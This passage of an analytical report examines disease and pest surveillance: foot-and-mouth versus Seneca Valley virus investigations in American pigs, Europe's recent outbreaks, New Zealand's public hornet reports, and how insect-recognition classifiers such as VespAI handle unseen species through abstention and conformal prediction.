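The next blister a vet sees will almost certainly be Seneca Valley virus. The spread of this harmless virus makes each blister less likely to be foot-and-mouth, but it doesn't make foot-and-mouth any less likely to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that foot-and-mouth reaches American pigs once in 50 years. One investigation in 650 would find it if there were 13 a year, but only one in about 97,000 would if there were 1,931 a year. Ignoring blisters would do the same harm in either case, because the country would miss the same single outbreak.

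The harmless cases make the disease more expensive to catch. If a missed case led to a loss like Britain's £8 billion and a reported one cost nothing, an investigation with a one in 97,000 chance of finding the disease would be worth up to about £83,000. Both assumptions overstate the value of investigating, since some missed cases would die out on their own and a reported one would still mean a cull. If the avoidable loss were a tenth as large, the investigation would be worth about £8,000, which may be less than a slaughterhouse loses when it has to throw away a day's carcasses. The case for investigating is therefore strong on a farm that can wait six hours, but weaker at a slaughterhouse that sees blisters every day and gets its results late.

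### Did people stop reporting?

Investigations rose to 1,931, so people were still reporting, but most of the reports probably did not come from farmers. The Swine Health Information Center's *SHIC-Funded MSHMP Study Sheds Light on Senecavirus A Incidence* reports that generally fewer than 2.5 per cent of the American breeding herds studied had a new outbreak of Seneca Valley virus in any year from 2015 to 2024. The study followed about 1,100 herds with some 60 per cent of the country's sows, so fewer than 30 of these herds had a new outbreak each year. Even allowing for the sows outside the study, breeding farms can account for only a small part of more than a thousand investigations a year. Farms that fatten pigs, which the study did not focus on, must have added some.

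State officials had set up their working group because investigations at slaughterhouses were increasing. Federal meat inspectors work there, and their agency requires them to notify animal health officials immediately when they see blisters. The inspectors don't own the pigs, so they have less to lose from a delay than a farmer does. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that inspectors didn't tire of reporting, but they are little evidence about farmers, who would see an outbreak earlier.

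The decline after 2020 is harder to interpret. Fewer pigs may have had blisters, or fewer people may have reported them. The Department of Agriculture was also changing how it handled samples from the busiest slaughterhouses, which may have affected what it counted as an investigation. Measuring fatigue directly would require finding blistered pigs that nobody had reported.

### Making each investigation cheaper

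The department still requires reports but has reduced the work that follows. Under the 2016 revision, when officials suspect Seneca Valley virus, the case can get second priority at most at the national laboratory. If a diagnostician has investigated a herd within the past 14 days and Plum Island has found no foot-and-mouth disease, the herd's vet may take the samples at farms linked to that herd.

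Because officials give testing a lower priority where Seneca Valley virus is common, a real case of foot-and-mouth there could start further down the testing queue. The New York encephalitis outbreak illustrates the risk of using a familiar explanation to decide how urgently to test for an unfamiliar one. The regional test reduces that risk, because a positive result raises the priority at once. Officials who rely on Plum Island alone, as in Wisconsin, don't have that protection.

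A larger change applies only to slaughterhouses with many past cases. In 2019 the department began a pilot in which selected regional laboratories tested these plants' samples for both viruses at once, and in 2022 it made the scheme long-term. State officials still found the daily burden too heavy. USDA APHIS's *FMD/SVA Swine Vesicular Testing Guidance* (2026), issued in March, lets the laboratories test the samples without anyone opening a foreign animal disease investigation. What they send on to Plum Island depends on the result:

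- any sample that might contain foot-and-mouth virus: all of them
- samples in which the test finds neither virus: all of them
- samples with Seneca Valley virus and no sign of foot-and-mouth: a random 5 per cent

It makes sense to send on every sample in which the laboratory found nothing, because something caused the blister. If it wasn't Seneca Valley virus, foot-and-mouth becomes more likely, as does a poor sample or a faulty test. The smallpox protocol has a similar step for rashes that tests can't explain.

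The rule also limits the risk of checking only 5 per cent of the rest. If the regional test missed foot-and-mouth in a pig that had no other virus, the result would be "neither", and Plum Island would see the sample. A miss could escape review only if the pig had both viruses. A fault that hid foot-and-mouth in such pigs could last a while. It would have to affect 14 samples before there was an even chance that one had gone to Plum Island, and 59 before the chance reached 95 per cent. Pigs with both infections are presumably very rare in a country without foot-and-mouth, but they would be less rare if foot-and-mouth reached a plant where Seneca Valley virus was already common.

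Blisters anywhere else still require a full investigation with duplicate samples.

### Real outbreaks in Europe

Foot-and-mouth disease reached several European countries in 2025 and 2026. After the German case, Hungary detected it on 3 March 2025 and Slovakia confirmed it on 20 March. *Simulating the Spread of Foot-and-Mouth Disease in Densely Populated Areas* reports eleven outbreaks across the two countries in just over a month. Cyprus reported its first case of a different strain on 19 February 2026, and the Greek island of Lesvos followed on 15 March. *Global resurgence and geographic expansion of SAT1 foot-and-mouth disease* (Aravindan and Goggolidou, 2026) found from official reports that Cyprus had culled or disposed of 80,494 animals and Lesvos 61,413 by the end of July. Those reports date an outbreak from the official event, so they are a poor guide to how long farmers had been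 seeing sick animals.

These outbreaks mainly affected cattle, buffalo, sheep and goats, so they don't show whether people used to seeing Seneca Valley virus in pigs would still report a case that could be foot-and-mouth disease. Germany had not seen the disease since 1988, and its case shows in detail how an outbreak can go unreported even when nobody is tired of false alarms.

On 1 January 2025 the buffalo began behaving slightly oddly and were reluctant to feed. By 3 January they were eating much less, and the next day a calf was lame. Two cows died on 5 January, and a third animal soon afterwards. The owner took the third carcass to the state veterinary laboratory to find out why it had died. On 8 January a rendering truck collected the first two carcasses, from which nobody had taken samples, and drove on to six more farms.

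The laboratory's post-mortem found damage to the mouth, stomach, lungs and heart, and staff ran their standard tests for diseases that could explain it. The foot-and-mouth test came back strongly positive on 9 January. The authorities declared an official suspicion only after that result, and the national reference laboratory confirmed the disease the next day. Eschbaumer and colleagues don't mention the owner or a vet first suspecting another disease.

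Confirmation therefore took one day, but the animals had been ill for eight days before there was a suspected case to confirm. When officials examined the remaining buffalo on 10 January, nine of the 11 had healing mouth sores, the oldest of which were clearly more than a week old. Anyone who had checked an affected animal's mouth on 3 January could probably have raised the alarm before the truck came. Meanwhile, livestock traffic continued as normal. About 200,000 animals travelled to or from farms in Berlin and Brandenburg between 1 December and 10 January, an average of nearly 5,000 a day.

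The virus never spread beyond the herd, even to the farms on the truck's route. The farm was in an area with few livestock and had little contact with other farms, but the outcome was still partly luck. When the researchers simulated an outbreak starting there, with a cull of all susceptible animals within a kilometre, the disease stayed in the one herd in only 24 per cent of runs.

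## Public reports of yellow-legged hornets in New Zealand

American officials rely mostly on vets and meat inspectors to report blistered pigs, but the New Zealand government asked everyone to look for yellow-legged hornets after the bee-killing species turned up in Auckland in October 2025. A year later, people had sent in more than 18,200 reports of suspected sightings, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI).

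The yellow-legged hornet, *Vespa velutina*, comes from South-East Asia and has spread to Europe and the United States. It hovers at the entrance to a beehive and catches honeybees in flight, which can eventually stop the other bees from foraging. Pest Free Kaipātiki, a local conservation group, reports in *Yellow-legged Hornets in Kaipātiki* (2025) that one queen can produce 12,000 to 15,000 hornets in a season.

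On 17 October, biosecurity officers removed a yellow-legged hornet queen and the small nest it was building in Glenfield, on Auckland's North Shore. It was the first queen of the species found in the country, according to MPI's *Public urged to look out for hornets in Auckland*, although people had spotted two males in other suburbs earlier that year.

New Zealand has no other hornets, so the lookalikes are smaller wasps, mainly the common wasp, the German wasp and two kinds of paper wasp. These are pests too, and beekeepers help everyone by destroying their nests. The ministry wants both wasps' and hornets' nests gone, but an official question-and-answer sheet, ApiNZ's *The yellow-legged hornet (Vespa velutina)* (2025), advises beekeepers who find a hornets' nest to leave it alone, photograph it and report it.

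### Evidence instead of confidence

At first the ministry asked people to report any suspected hornet or nest. By early November it had received more than 1,000 notifications and had narrowed the request. MPI's *Aucklanders urged to stay alert for yellow-legged hornets* asks people to report only if they have a specimen, a clear photo or a possible nest.

Under this rule, people should report an insect they photographed even if they are unsure what it is, but not one they only saw fly past, even if they are certain. The rule is based on how easily someone else can check the report. Like the 4 cm line for toads, it doesn't depend on how sure the finder feels. A specialist can often identify an insect from a clear photo, but somebody has to check a description of a big dark wasp near the shed in person, and they can't confirm what it was if the insect has gone.

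The rule also discards some real sightings, because hornets can fly off before anyone photographs them. Suppose people who see a hornet get a usable photo three times in ten. If ten people separately see hornets from the same nest, the chance that none of them gets a photo is only about 3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if one person sees a lone queen once. The rule is therefore most likely to miss a nest in spring, when the nest has a queen and few or no workers, which is when the ministry introduced the rule. Accepting reports of possible nests without a photo reduces this risk, but only if the finder sees the nest as well as the hornet.

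The ministry later relaxed the rule. In March 2026 it asked people for their location and did not mention evidence, and in its latest instructions it asks for a photo "if possible". It doesn't explain the change, but a lighter workload is unlikely to be the reason, since thousands of reports a month were still arriving in March. By then, field teams could follow hornets back to their nests, which may have made a location useful even without a photo. Pest Free Kaipātiki, a group based where most of the hornets were, tells members to report any suspicious wasp even if they can't identify it.

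### From a report to a search

People could report a hornet with a photo, but a photo alone could not confirm a find. According to MPI's *Biosecurity New Zealand expands hornet search*, this was because some people were copying published pictures of the hornet and posting them on social media as new discoveries. Staff therefore went out to try to collect a sample. The official count of queens included only those identified from specimens. In mid-November, the ministry also had photos of another queen and two males, which it listed as suspected.

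Staff did act on weaker evidence when little was at stake. RNZ's *Hornet invasion* (2025) reports that unconfirmed notifications helped them decide where to put the first traps. One wrong report can lead staff to put a trap in the wrong garden, but a cluster of reports is a reasonable guide to where hornets might be.

After a confirmed find, staff set traps densely within 1 km of it and more thinly out to 5 km, a limit the ministry extended to 11 km in December. They also searched every property within 200 metres. They had covered more than 2,100 properties by late November, and these searches found many of the nests and queens, according to MPI's *Push to eliminate hornets intensifies*. In one search near earlier finds, MPI staff discovered two nests just over 100 metres apart, neither bigger than a cricket ball.

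This is the best reason for telling people not to destroy a nest themselves. A householder who sprays a nest without reporting it may destroy it, but nobody then searches the neighbours' gardens for others. The ministry also learns from the nests it collects. In February 2026 Mike Inglis, its northern biosecurity commissioner, said that dissections had found no new queens that season, so there was still time to destroy the colonies before they could spread. Genetic tests showed that the hornets were closely related, which suggested a single small population.

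Staff can also catch a live worker, attach a tiny radio transmitter and follow it to its nest, usually within a few hours. This method had helped to find 10 of the 51 nests destroyed by early February, according to *Yellow‑legged hornet spread to Northland* (Curtis, 2026). It doesn't work early in the season, because workers weighing less than about 300 milligrams can't carry the transmitter.

Hornets are also dangerous to whoever finds them. They defend their nests in groups and can sting repeatedly, spray venom, and sting through an ordinary beekeeping suit.

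Leaving a nest in place for a day or two until an official arrives is fairly safe because a nest, unlike a toad, can't move away, and the colony doesn't produce new queens until late in the season. A single flying hornet may be gone by then, and the advice about it is less consistent. One answer in the sheet for beekeepers says to photograph a suspected hornet and catch it if that is safe. Another, about watching hives, says there is no need to catch or kill hornets because it helps to know where they are active.

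### Homemade traps

Brad Windust, a biosecurity worker and former beekeeper from Northland, north of Auckland, wanted every household in the Auckland region to set a trap. Inglis warned that traps would also catch many bees, flies and other insects. Windust replied that in the affected area this was "the least of your worries", because hornets would kill far more bees than the traps would.

Later in November, MPI published *How to build a homemade hornet trap* (2025), which tells people to check the trap at least once a week, photograph and report any suspected hornet, and not try to remove a live one. Pest Free Kaipātiki still advises against homemade traps. It says that yellow-legged hornets made up only 1 per cent of the insects in wasp traps overseas, and that killing individual workers does little to a colony because it can replace them.

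A trap can hold a hornet long enough for someone to photograph it, which solves the main problem with the evidence rule. But the trap's owner still has to pick the hornet out from a bottle of drowned wasps, because the ministry doesn't screen the contents of public traps. By 26 November the ministry had more than 600 traps of its own, but they had accounted for only two finds. It expected to catch more hornets once nests had produced workers.

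In Britain, the National Bee Unit warns beekeepers that its monitoring trap for the yellow-legged hornet will also catch the native European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, and other beneficial insects. It asks people to check the trap, preferably every day, and release these insects. Some European countries protect the European hornet by law, so mistaking it for the yellow-legged hornet can do the same kind of harm as mistaking a native frog for a cane toad, whereas killing a German wasp by mistake in New Zealand does no such harm.

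### How many reports were right

The ministry's updates give the number of notifications and the number of finds, but not the share of notifications that were correct. RNZ's *More yellow-legged hornet queens found in Auckland* (2026) reports that only a small number of the first 10,270 notifications were of hornets. A report from Whangārei, in Northland, caused some alarm because the species might have spread beyond Auckland, but the nest belonged to common wasps. According to Curtis's *MPI confirms 12 hornets in Auckland and a false alarm in Otaika* (2025), Inglis was unconcerned about such mistakes and told people, "If in doubt, take a photograph, report it".

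Two later counts come from Scoop's *New Technology Introduced For Autumn Push In Hornet Eradication* and the New Zealand Government's *New research to support yellow-legged hornet response* (2026). All the figures are running totals, and the notification counts are minimum or approximate.

| Date | Notifications | Queens | Nests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | 1,000 | 4 | not given | MPI |
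| Late November 2025 | 4,000 | 27 | 17 | MPI |
| 27 January 2026 | 10,270 | 45 | at least 32 | RNZ |
| March 2026 | 15,610 | 75 | 127 | Scoop |
| June 2026 | 17,850 | 77 | 132 | New Zealand Government |
| Latest update, spring 2026 | 18,200 | 77 | 133 | MPI |

A government statement on 14 September still gave 132 nests. The ministry later gave 133, although it says there has been no sign of hornets since April. It doesn't explain the extra nest, which may be an old one or reflect a corrected count.

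The 133 nests equal 0.7 per cent of the 18,200 notifications, but the true share of correct reports could be higher or lower, because this figure contains two opposing errors of unknown size. Staff found many nests by searching gardens or tracking worker hornets, so counting every nest as a correct report overstates the public's accuracy. Counting each nest only once understates it, because several neighbours may have correctly reported the same nest or the workers flying from it.

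The share of New Zealand reports that were correct was probably well above 0.01 per cent, which is the share for British sightings according to one unconfirmed claim. At that rate, 18,200 notifications would include about two real hornets, but the ministry attributed much of its total of 75 queens and 127 nests in March to reports from the public. Even a sound British figure would not apply to Auckland, because accuracy depends on how common the species is where people are looking, as with the Sydney toad calls.

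Records from Spain give a count of mistakes but no error rate either. The yellow-legged hornet reached the Balearic Islands in 2015, and the next year researchers launched VespApp, a website and phone app where people could submit photos of suspicious insects and nests. Experts checked every submission and asked for more pictures when a photo showed a nest with no insects on it. *Non-target fauna reported through VespApp* (Herrera, Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) lists 571 records of other insects from May 2016 to December 2024, all but three of them from Spain.

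The share of identified reports that were wrong can't be calculated yet, because the team is publishing the records of real hornets separately. It would be half if there were also 571 real hornets, and 92 per cent if there were 50. The app's 571 mistaken reports created little work, at about 67 a year. New Zealand received roughly 100 notifications a day between late November and late January, after a national advertising campaign, and most were presumably wrong.

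### Critics of the response

Windust thought the ministry should have acted when the males turned up in June and July, instead of handing out leaflets. According to *Asian hornet threat* (Curtis, 2025), he demanded in a late November petition a response covering a 30 km radius, 10,000 free traps for households and ten times as many people on the ground. Inglis replied that the ministry had alerted councils and industry groups in July, had responded extremely quickly once it found the queens, and was following expert advice.

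Genetic evidence partly supports Windust. The male that the ministry caught in June was so similar to the queens that it probably came from the same nest, which means a colony had already bred in Auckland before the response began. New queens leave the nest in autumn, so these had probably left by June, too early for action in July to stop them. The ministry could have set traps for the spring, as Windust wanted, but its experience in November suggests that the traps would have caught few queens. Searching gardens worked better, but in July nobody knew to start in Glenfield, because neither male had been found there.

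Jack Craw, deputy chair of Northland's regional council, said that the ministry had been "a bit slow getting off the mark" but was now "doing a pretty good job". Pete Davies, a British hornet specialist who was advising the response, said in March that it had more resources than any he had seen overseas. His role makes his praise less independent than Craw's.

Windust and the ministry also disagreed about whether the hornets had spread beyond Auckland. The ministry's advisers said that queens don't travel far when food is plentiful, and Inglis cited more than 11,060 notifications from around the country as further evidence that the hornets had not spread. Windust objected that a queen could have travelled in a vehicle, and that the ministry would not find hornets in places where it wasn't looking.

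False alarms from the rest of the country are some evidence for Inglis's view, because they show that people there were looking and finding only wasps. The national total is weaker evidence about any one region, since it doesn't show how many reports came from there. In November Windust also thought the hornets were unlikely to have left the Auckland region. No find outside the region had been confirmed by late January, and no later update mentions one.

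Black (2026), a professor at Lincoln University, criticised the ministry's communication more than its fieldwork. She found official information "scant and inconsistent" in November and December, the critical months for surveillance, and thought New Zealanders were tired of hearing about new pests. She left open whether the ministry had done enough early on. Notifications increased tenfold between early November and late January, so people were not too tired to report, but better publicity might have prompted more reports.

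### Two years without a find

Nobody has seen a yellow-legged hornet in New Zealand since early April 2026. Under international standards, New Zealand can declare the species eradicated after two years of surveillance without a find, according to the New Zealand Government's *Hornets' eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026). If the two years run from the last sighting, the earliest it could do so is April 2028.

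The first months of that period provide little evidence about whether any hornets are left. Workers die in winter, and mated queens hibernate in sheltered places such as hollow trees and buildings, so people would have seen almost no hornets even if some had survived. The first real test came in spring, when surviving queens would emerge and build new nests. Phil Lester, an entomologist on the ministry's advisory group, warned in *NZ may be winning the fight against the invasive yellow-legged hornet* (Lester, 2026) that missing a single nest could undo the year's progress.

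A second season without a find makes it less likely that hornets remain. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a one in five chance that a queen survived the winter, and that a season of surveillance would find its colony four times in five. The chance that hornets remain is about 5 per cent after one season without a find and about 1 per cent after two. The second season should lower the chance even further than this, because a colony missed in the first could produce many queens, and their colonies would be much harder to miss.

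But if people lose interest and surveillance has only a 40 per cent chance of finding a colony, the chance that hornets remain after two clear seasons is still about 8 per cent. If the hornets have gone, every report in those two years will be a false alarm, yet the ministry needs people to keep sending them. As with the pig blisters, a fall in reports would be hard to interpret.

The ministry therefore has reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the public. Over the winter it kept checking traps and beehives. It has also tried cameras that recognise hornets, and scientists planned to test Auckland's streams for traces of hornet DNA. *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets* (Ilanko, 2026) describes the DNA method as new to an insect response in New Zealand. In spring, search teams resumed looking for queens and small nests, but had found none by 9 November 2026, according to Pest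 Free Kaipātiki.

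## Insect-recognition systems and species they have not seen

New Zealand's hornet response has tried cameras from the University of Exeter that run a system called VespAI. It distinguishes yellow-legged hornets from other insects that visit a dish of bait, including the European hornet, which is native to Britain. O’Shea-Wheller, Corbett and colleagues (2024), in *VespAI*, wanted an alternative to reports from the British public, only 0.06 per cent of which were correct. Earlier automatic monitors classified the yellow-legged hornet with about 75 to 83 per cent accuracy, but some confused it with other hornets or honeybees. These accuracies aren't comparable with the 0.06 per cent, because the share of public reports that are correct depends on how rare the hornet is in Britain.

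### A picture for someone to check

A VespAI station has a camera 21 cm above a plain board, with a sponge soaked in wasp attractant below it. A small, cheap computer analyses the video on the spot. It stays idle until something moves, then discards any object outside the known size range of hornets. A neural network processes the remaining pictures, marks each hornet, labels it yellow-legged or European, and attaches a confidence score. It does not label other insects. According to the University of Exeter, if the network labels a hornet yellow-legged, the station sends the picture to a user, who confirms or rejects the identification.

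VespAI doesn't kill the insects it detects. Its developers wrote in The Conversation that hornets have to stay alive because tracking them to the nest is the only proven way to destroy a colony. If a European hornet sets off a false alarm, it flies away unharmed, and someone only has to look at a photograph.

The reliability of a human check depends on who looks at the picture. The user may be an official, but may also be a beekeeper or a landowner, and most reports from the British public are of native species. Specialists are much more reliable. Defra's *Yellow-legged hornet, also known as Asian hornet* (2020), a British government page with later updates, explains that specialists can usually confirm a sighting from a clear photograph, and that from 2026 hornets are no longer routinely sent to a laboratory. A picture that comes straight from a station also has a known time and place, so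 nobody can pass off a published picture as a new find, as some people did in New Zealand.

### What the tests measured

The Exeter team collected 3,302 pictures at bait stations in Jersey, Portugal, France and Britain. The team trained the network on pictures from 2021 and tested it on 557 from 2022, taken at different stations, so no hornet appeared in both sets.

Training on lookalikes let the network accept detections with lower confidence scores. One version was trained on 2,147 pictures, mostly of hornets, and a second on the same pictures plus 598 of other insects, mainly wasps. Both were accurate at their best settings. But the first version reached its best results only when it ignored detections with a confidence score below about 0.67, presumably because it gave some wasps middling scores as hornets. The second version could accept scores as low as 0.19. It reached an F1 score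 of 0.994, which combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of hornets that the system finds.

In 2023 the team ran 55 field trials at two sites in Jersey, where both hornets occur, and checked more than 5,500 pictures by hand. Precision for the yellow-legged hornet averaged at least 99 per cent. Recall averaged more than 93 per cent across five camera models, and at least 96 per cent with the best one. O'Shea-Wheller told the university's news service that the system "won't wrongly identify other species, or miss any Asian hornets that visit". That claim is stronger than the figures for single pictures support, but it is nearly right about misses, because a feeding hornet appears in several pictures, and when the network missed one in a picture, it always detected the same insect in a later one.

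Repeated pictures also give the network more chances to raise a false alarm. The paper reports a false positive rate of 1 per cent or less. If the rate were 1 per cent for each picture of a European hornet, and a hornet appeared in ten pictures, the chance of at least one false alert would be nearly 10 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because the rate may be well under 1 per cent and errors on the same insect tend to occur together. But if a British station had a thousand visits from European hornets for every visit from a yellow-legged one, even a 1 per cent chance per visit would produce ten false alerts for each real one.

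VespAI's published precision doesn't show how reliable its alerts would be where yellow-legged hornets are almost absent, because yellow-legged and European hornets were equally common in the 2022 test and both visited the Jersey sites. A small error rate matters more where the target is almost absent, as with BioWatch's air samplers. False alarms are less of a problem for VespAI than for BioWatch because a person can check the picture and dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

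### The New Zealand cameras

The university planned to deploy more prototypes in 2024 with the British government and beekeepers' groups. In March 2026 some of its cameras reached Auckland. KVH's *Biosecurity responses update* (2026), a kiwifruit industry bulletin dated 26 March, announced that tests would begin the following week. MPI planned to put the cameras at feeding stations that catch hornets alive. Staff had been spending longer watching these stations as hornets became scarcer, and MPI wanted the cameras to find areas of high activity and free staff for other work.

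The last sighting came in early April, so the cameras probably had live hornets to detect for only a few days. After that, a lack of detections could not show whether the cameras worked. The following months could still have been used to measure how often the network mistakes Auckland's wasps for hornets, but neither the ministry nor the university appears to have published a count. In September the New Zealand Government listed the cameras among the tools used in the response but gave no results.

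### Why a classifier gives a familiar name

VespAI's bait attracts a limited range of insects, the background never changes, and the network has to distinguish only two kinds of hornet. O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues plan to add two more, the Oriental hornet and the northern giant hornet. If one of these landed at a station now, it would probably pass the size check. The network might label it yellow-legged, in which case the user would receive a picture and could notice the mistake. But if the network labelled it European, or gave it no label, nobody would receive a picture.

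Most image classifiers cannot leave an insect unlabelled. They score each species on a fixed list, then convert the scores into shares of 100 per cent. The share for species *i* is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over every species on the list, where z is the score. The list has no entry for "none of these", so the full 100 per cent always goes to known species.

As with the frog's *Brucella*, a poor fit can still get a large share of the probability. If a classifier with three species gives a picture scores of 11, 6 and 5, the first species gets 99.1 per cent. A picture that scores 1, −4 and −5 fits all three species far worse, but the first species still gets 99.1 per cent because the gaps between the scores are the same.

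Adding species to a system's training data helps it identify only those species. SpeciesNet, a widely used system for identifying animals in wildlife photographs, was trained on more than 60 million pictures of about 2,000 species. It still cannot identify a species missing from those pictures (*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, 2025).

Some unknown classes are easy to reject. A moth classifier shown a beetle, for example, may give every known species a low score. Species that differ from a known one only in a detail are harder to reject. During training, a network learns to measure whatever separates the species it is given. If wing colour is enough to tell two moths apart, the network may never learn to measure the wing markings that would distinguish a third species with the same colours. Its measurements of the third species then resemble those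 of a typical example of one of the first two. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such insects as "confidently absorbed" by a known species.

### Mosquitoes from outside the list

Mosquito control programmes face this problem all the time. Scientists have described more than 3,500 species, only a few of which spread disease, and control measures depend on which ones are present. *Mosquito species identification using convolutional neural networks with a multitiered ensemble model* (Goodwin, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2021) suggests about 100 specimens per species as a guideline for reliable identification. Collecting that many for every species would take more than 350,000 mosquitoes, some from species that hardly anyone can find or identify.

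The researchers therefore built a system with a separate stage to decide whether a mosquito belonged to a known species. They photographed 2,696 mosquitoes of 67 species, most of them caught in the wild and many missing legs or scales. In each round of testing, they treated 16 species as known and the other 51 as unknown.

The system first runs a picture through two neural networks trained to recognise species. It passes their internal measurements, rather than their answers, to a group of other classifiers, which were trained on both known and unknown species and vote on whether the mosquito is known. If the vote is close, a further statistical model decides. The system names a species only if it classifies the mosquito as known. Goodwin and colleagues reasoned that nothing in a mosquito's appearance marks it as unknown, since that depends only on the network's training, so they looked for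 signs of unfamiliarity in the network's measurements.

The networks identified the 16 known species with 97 per cent accuracy when tested only on those species. Accuracy was 89 per cent with the extra stage in front and "unknown" as a possible answer. The table shows how often the extra stage correctly classified a mosquito as known or unknown.

| Mosquitoes in the test | Correct, counting each picture equally | Correct, counting each species equally |
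|---|---|---|
| Known species | 81 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Unknown species used to train the system to reject | 97 to 98 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Species absent from all training | 81 per cent | 89 per cent |

The last row is the relevant one for a newly arrived species. The system rejected nearly all the "unknown" mosquitoes whose species it had trained on, but those species were unknown only in that it had no names for them. It missed about one in five pictures of completely new species. Results also varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for pictures, so performance depended heavily on which species were new.

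In the first row, the system wrongly rejected about one in five pictures of species it knew. Unknown species made up about four-fifths of the test pictures, so the test understates how much these false alarms would matter in a district where most mosquitoes belong to known species. If 50 in 1,000 mosquitoes belonged to unknown species, the system would send about 220 to an expert at the same error rates. Only about 40 of those would belong to unknown species, and the system would misidentify another ten unknown mosquitoes as known species.

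Goodwin and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed unknown species because taxonomists learn to give only confident answers. A simpler version without the final model raised fewer false alarms and scored slightly higher on F1, at 87 per cent against 86, but it caught 89 per cent of unknown species instead of 94.

The system also rejected unknown species well even when its training included only a few specimens of them. The hard part is therefore recognising the first few specimens of a new mosquito. Once someone has collected those for training, the system should seldom mistake the species for a known one again.

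### Moths that live next door

By 2026, detectors of unknown insects had improved, but close relatives of known species were still the hardest to detect. Tan and colleagues tested their method, CUBE, on Open-Insect, a collection of insect pictures with three kinds of unknowns: species from the same part of Central America as the known ones, species from elsewhere, and insects that aren't moths.

CUBE draws a separate boundary around each known species, using pictures of extra species that are not among the possible answers. It matches each extra species with the known ones it most resembles. CUBE provisionally names each new picture, then checks whether the picture is closer to one of the nearby extra species than to the average picture of the named species. If so, that counts towards rejecting the picture.

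The test measures how often a randomly chosen unknown insect gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. An ordinary classifier, trained without extra species, scored 92.9 per cent on local unknowns and 96.7 per cent on insects other than moths. CUBE raised these to 95.8 and 99.1 per cent. Even with CUBE, local unknowns scored below known insects more than four times as often as the non-moths did.

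Tan and colleagues also used pictures from Barro Colorado Island, in Panama, as a separate source of unknowns. CUBE scored 96.1 per cent on the same measure, but its average precision was only 38.8 per cent. Average precision is roughly the share of rejected insects that really were unknown, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Unlike the first measure, it depends on how common unknowns are, so they were probably a small minority of this test. A user would find that most of the rejected insects were known species.

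A version of CUBE that also uses location did best in the main test but slightly worse than the plain version on the island pictures. Location is a natural clue, since most insects live where others of their species have been found. But this version lowers the score of any species photographed far from its recorded range. It could therefore mistake an invader it was trained to recognize for a local lookalike, much as West Nile virus was mistaken for St. Louis encephalitis in New York. Tan and colleagues don't report testing this.

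### Abstaining on a low score

*Selective classification* is the simplest published way to make a classifier abstain. The system answers when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise refers the input elsewhere. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, describe the aim as balancing *risk*, the error rate on the inputs the system answers, against *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers. Chow's rule, which assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, is an early version.

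If a classifier gets 100 pictures in 1,000 wrong, and 80 of the errors are among the 200 pictures with the lowest scores, referring those 200 reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent and coverage to 80 per cent. The method assumes that wrong answers tend to have low scores, but a new lookalike can score high. Goodwin and colleagues found that a plain threshold caught only 62 per cent of unknown mosquitoes, averaged over species, while their full system caught 94 per cent. The 38 per cent that the threshold missed scored high enough to pass and were given the name of a known species.

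Some systems give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. *A Swin Transformer-based model for mosquito species identification* describes a classifier that names only the genus when its score for the best species is too low. This is useful if every species in the genus requires the same action, but it still relies on an unseen species getting a low score.

### Sets of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. To get sets that contain the right species 90 per cent of the time, a developer first runs the classifier on calibration pictures, which show known species and were not used in training. For each picture, the developer subtracts the probability the classifier gave the true species from 1, so a larger result means a worse fit. With 99 calibration pictures, the 90th smallest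 result becomes the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for a new picture contains every species with a share of at least 20 per cent. If a picture gets 70 per cent for one species and 30 per cent for another, the set contains both, and the system can refer the picture. If the split is 95 and 5 per cent, the set contains only the first species, and the system can act on it.

The guarantee doesn't require an accurate classifier, though a poor one produces larger sets. But the new pictures must be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of species, places and equipment. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026) shows how much a change in conditions can matter. When tested on sounds recorded in conditions absent from its training, the software assigned 1,345 of 2,851 recordings of *Anopheles*, the genus that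 spreads malaria, to another genus. The species were familiar, but a guarantee calibrated on the old recordings would not have applied under the new conditions.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so it can leave a rare class almost unprotected. If 17 trucks in 1,000 have a failing part, a system can meet a 90 per cent target with correct sets for 900 healthy trucks and none of the failing ones. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class fixes this. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared separate cutoffs with a single shared one on 15 datasets, including card fraud, breast screening and truck failures. Each dataset had two classes, one rarer than the other, and the target was 90 per cent.

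| Method | Rare cases whose set included the right class | Share of all cases referred |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for both classes | 30.5 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| A cutoff for each class | 92.2 per cent | 38.3 per cent |
| A cutoff for each class, adjusted for costs | 97.7 per cent | 71.9 per cent |

With some classifiers, the single cutoff covered fewer than 1 per cent of truck failures. Separate cutoffs fixed this but led to many more referrals. The cost-adjusted version left people to decide nearly three-quarters of the cases, so it is worthwhile only if reviewers are cheap or mistakes are very expensive. Singh and colleagues report that it saved money, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give an average cost of 0.313 per case, but at 0.5 per review and the referral rate in the table, reviews alone would cost about 0.36 per case.

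Setting a separate cutoff for each species requires examples of that species. With a 90 per cent target and fewer than nine calibration examples of a rare species, the only way to keep the guarantee is to include that species in every set, which means referring nearly everything. With no examples, the system can't calculate a cutoff and has no name for the species to put in a set. Conformal prediction therefore gives no guarantee for a new lookalike species, because its sets never contain the right answer, whatever the target.

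The system might still refer the insect by luck, if the set has two names or none. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual input. But with the score they use, a set is empty only when no class gets a large enough share. If a new species closely resembles a known one, the known class can get a share of 99 per cent. The set then contains one wrong name, and the system acts on it without referring the insect.

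### Learning when the expert does better

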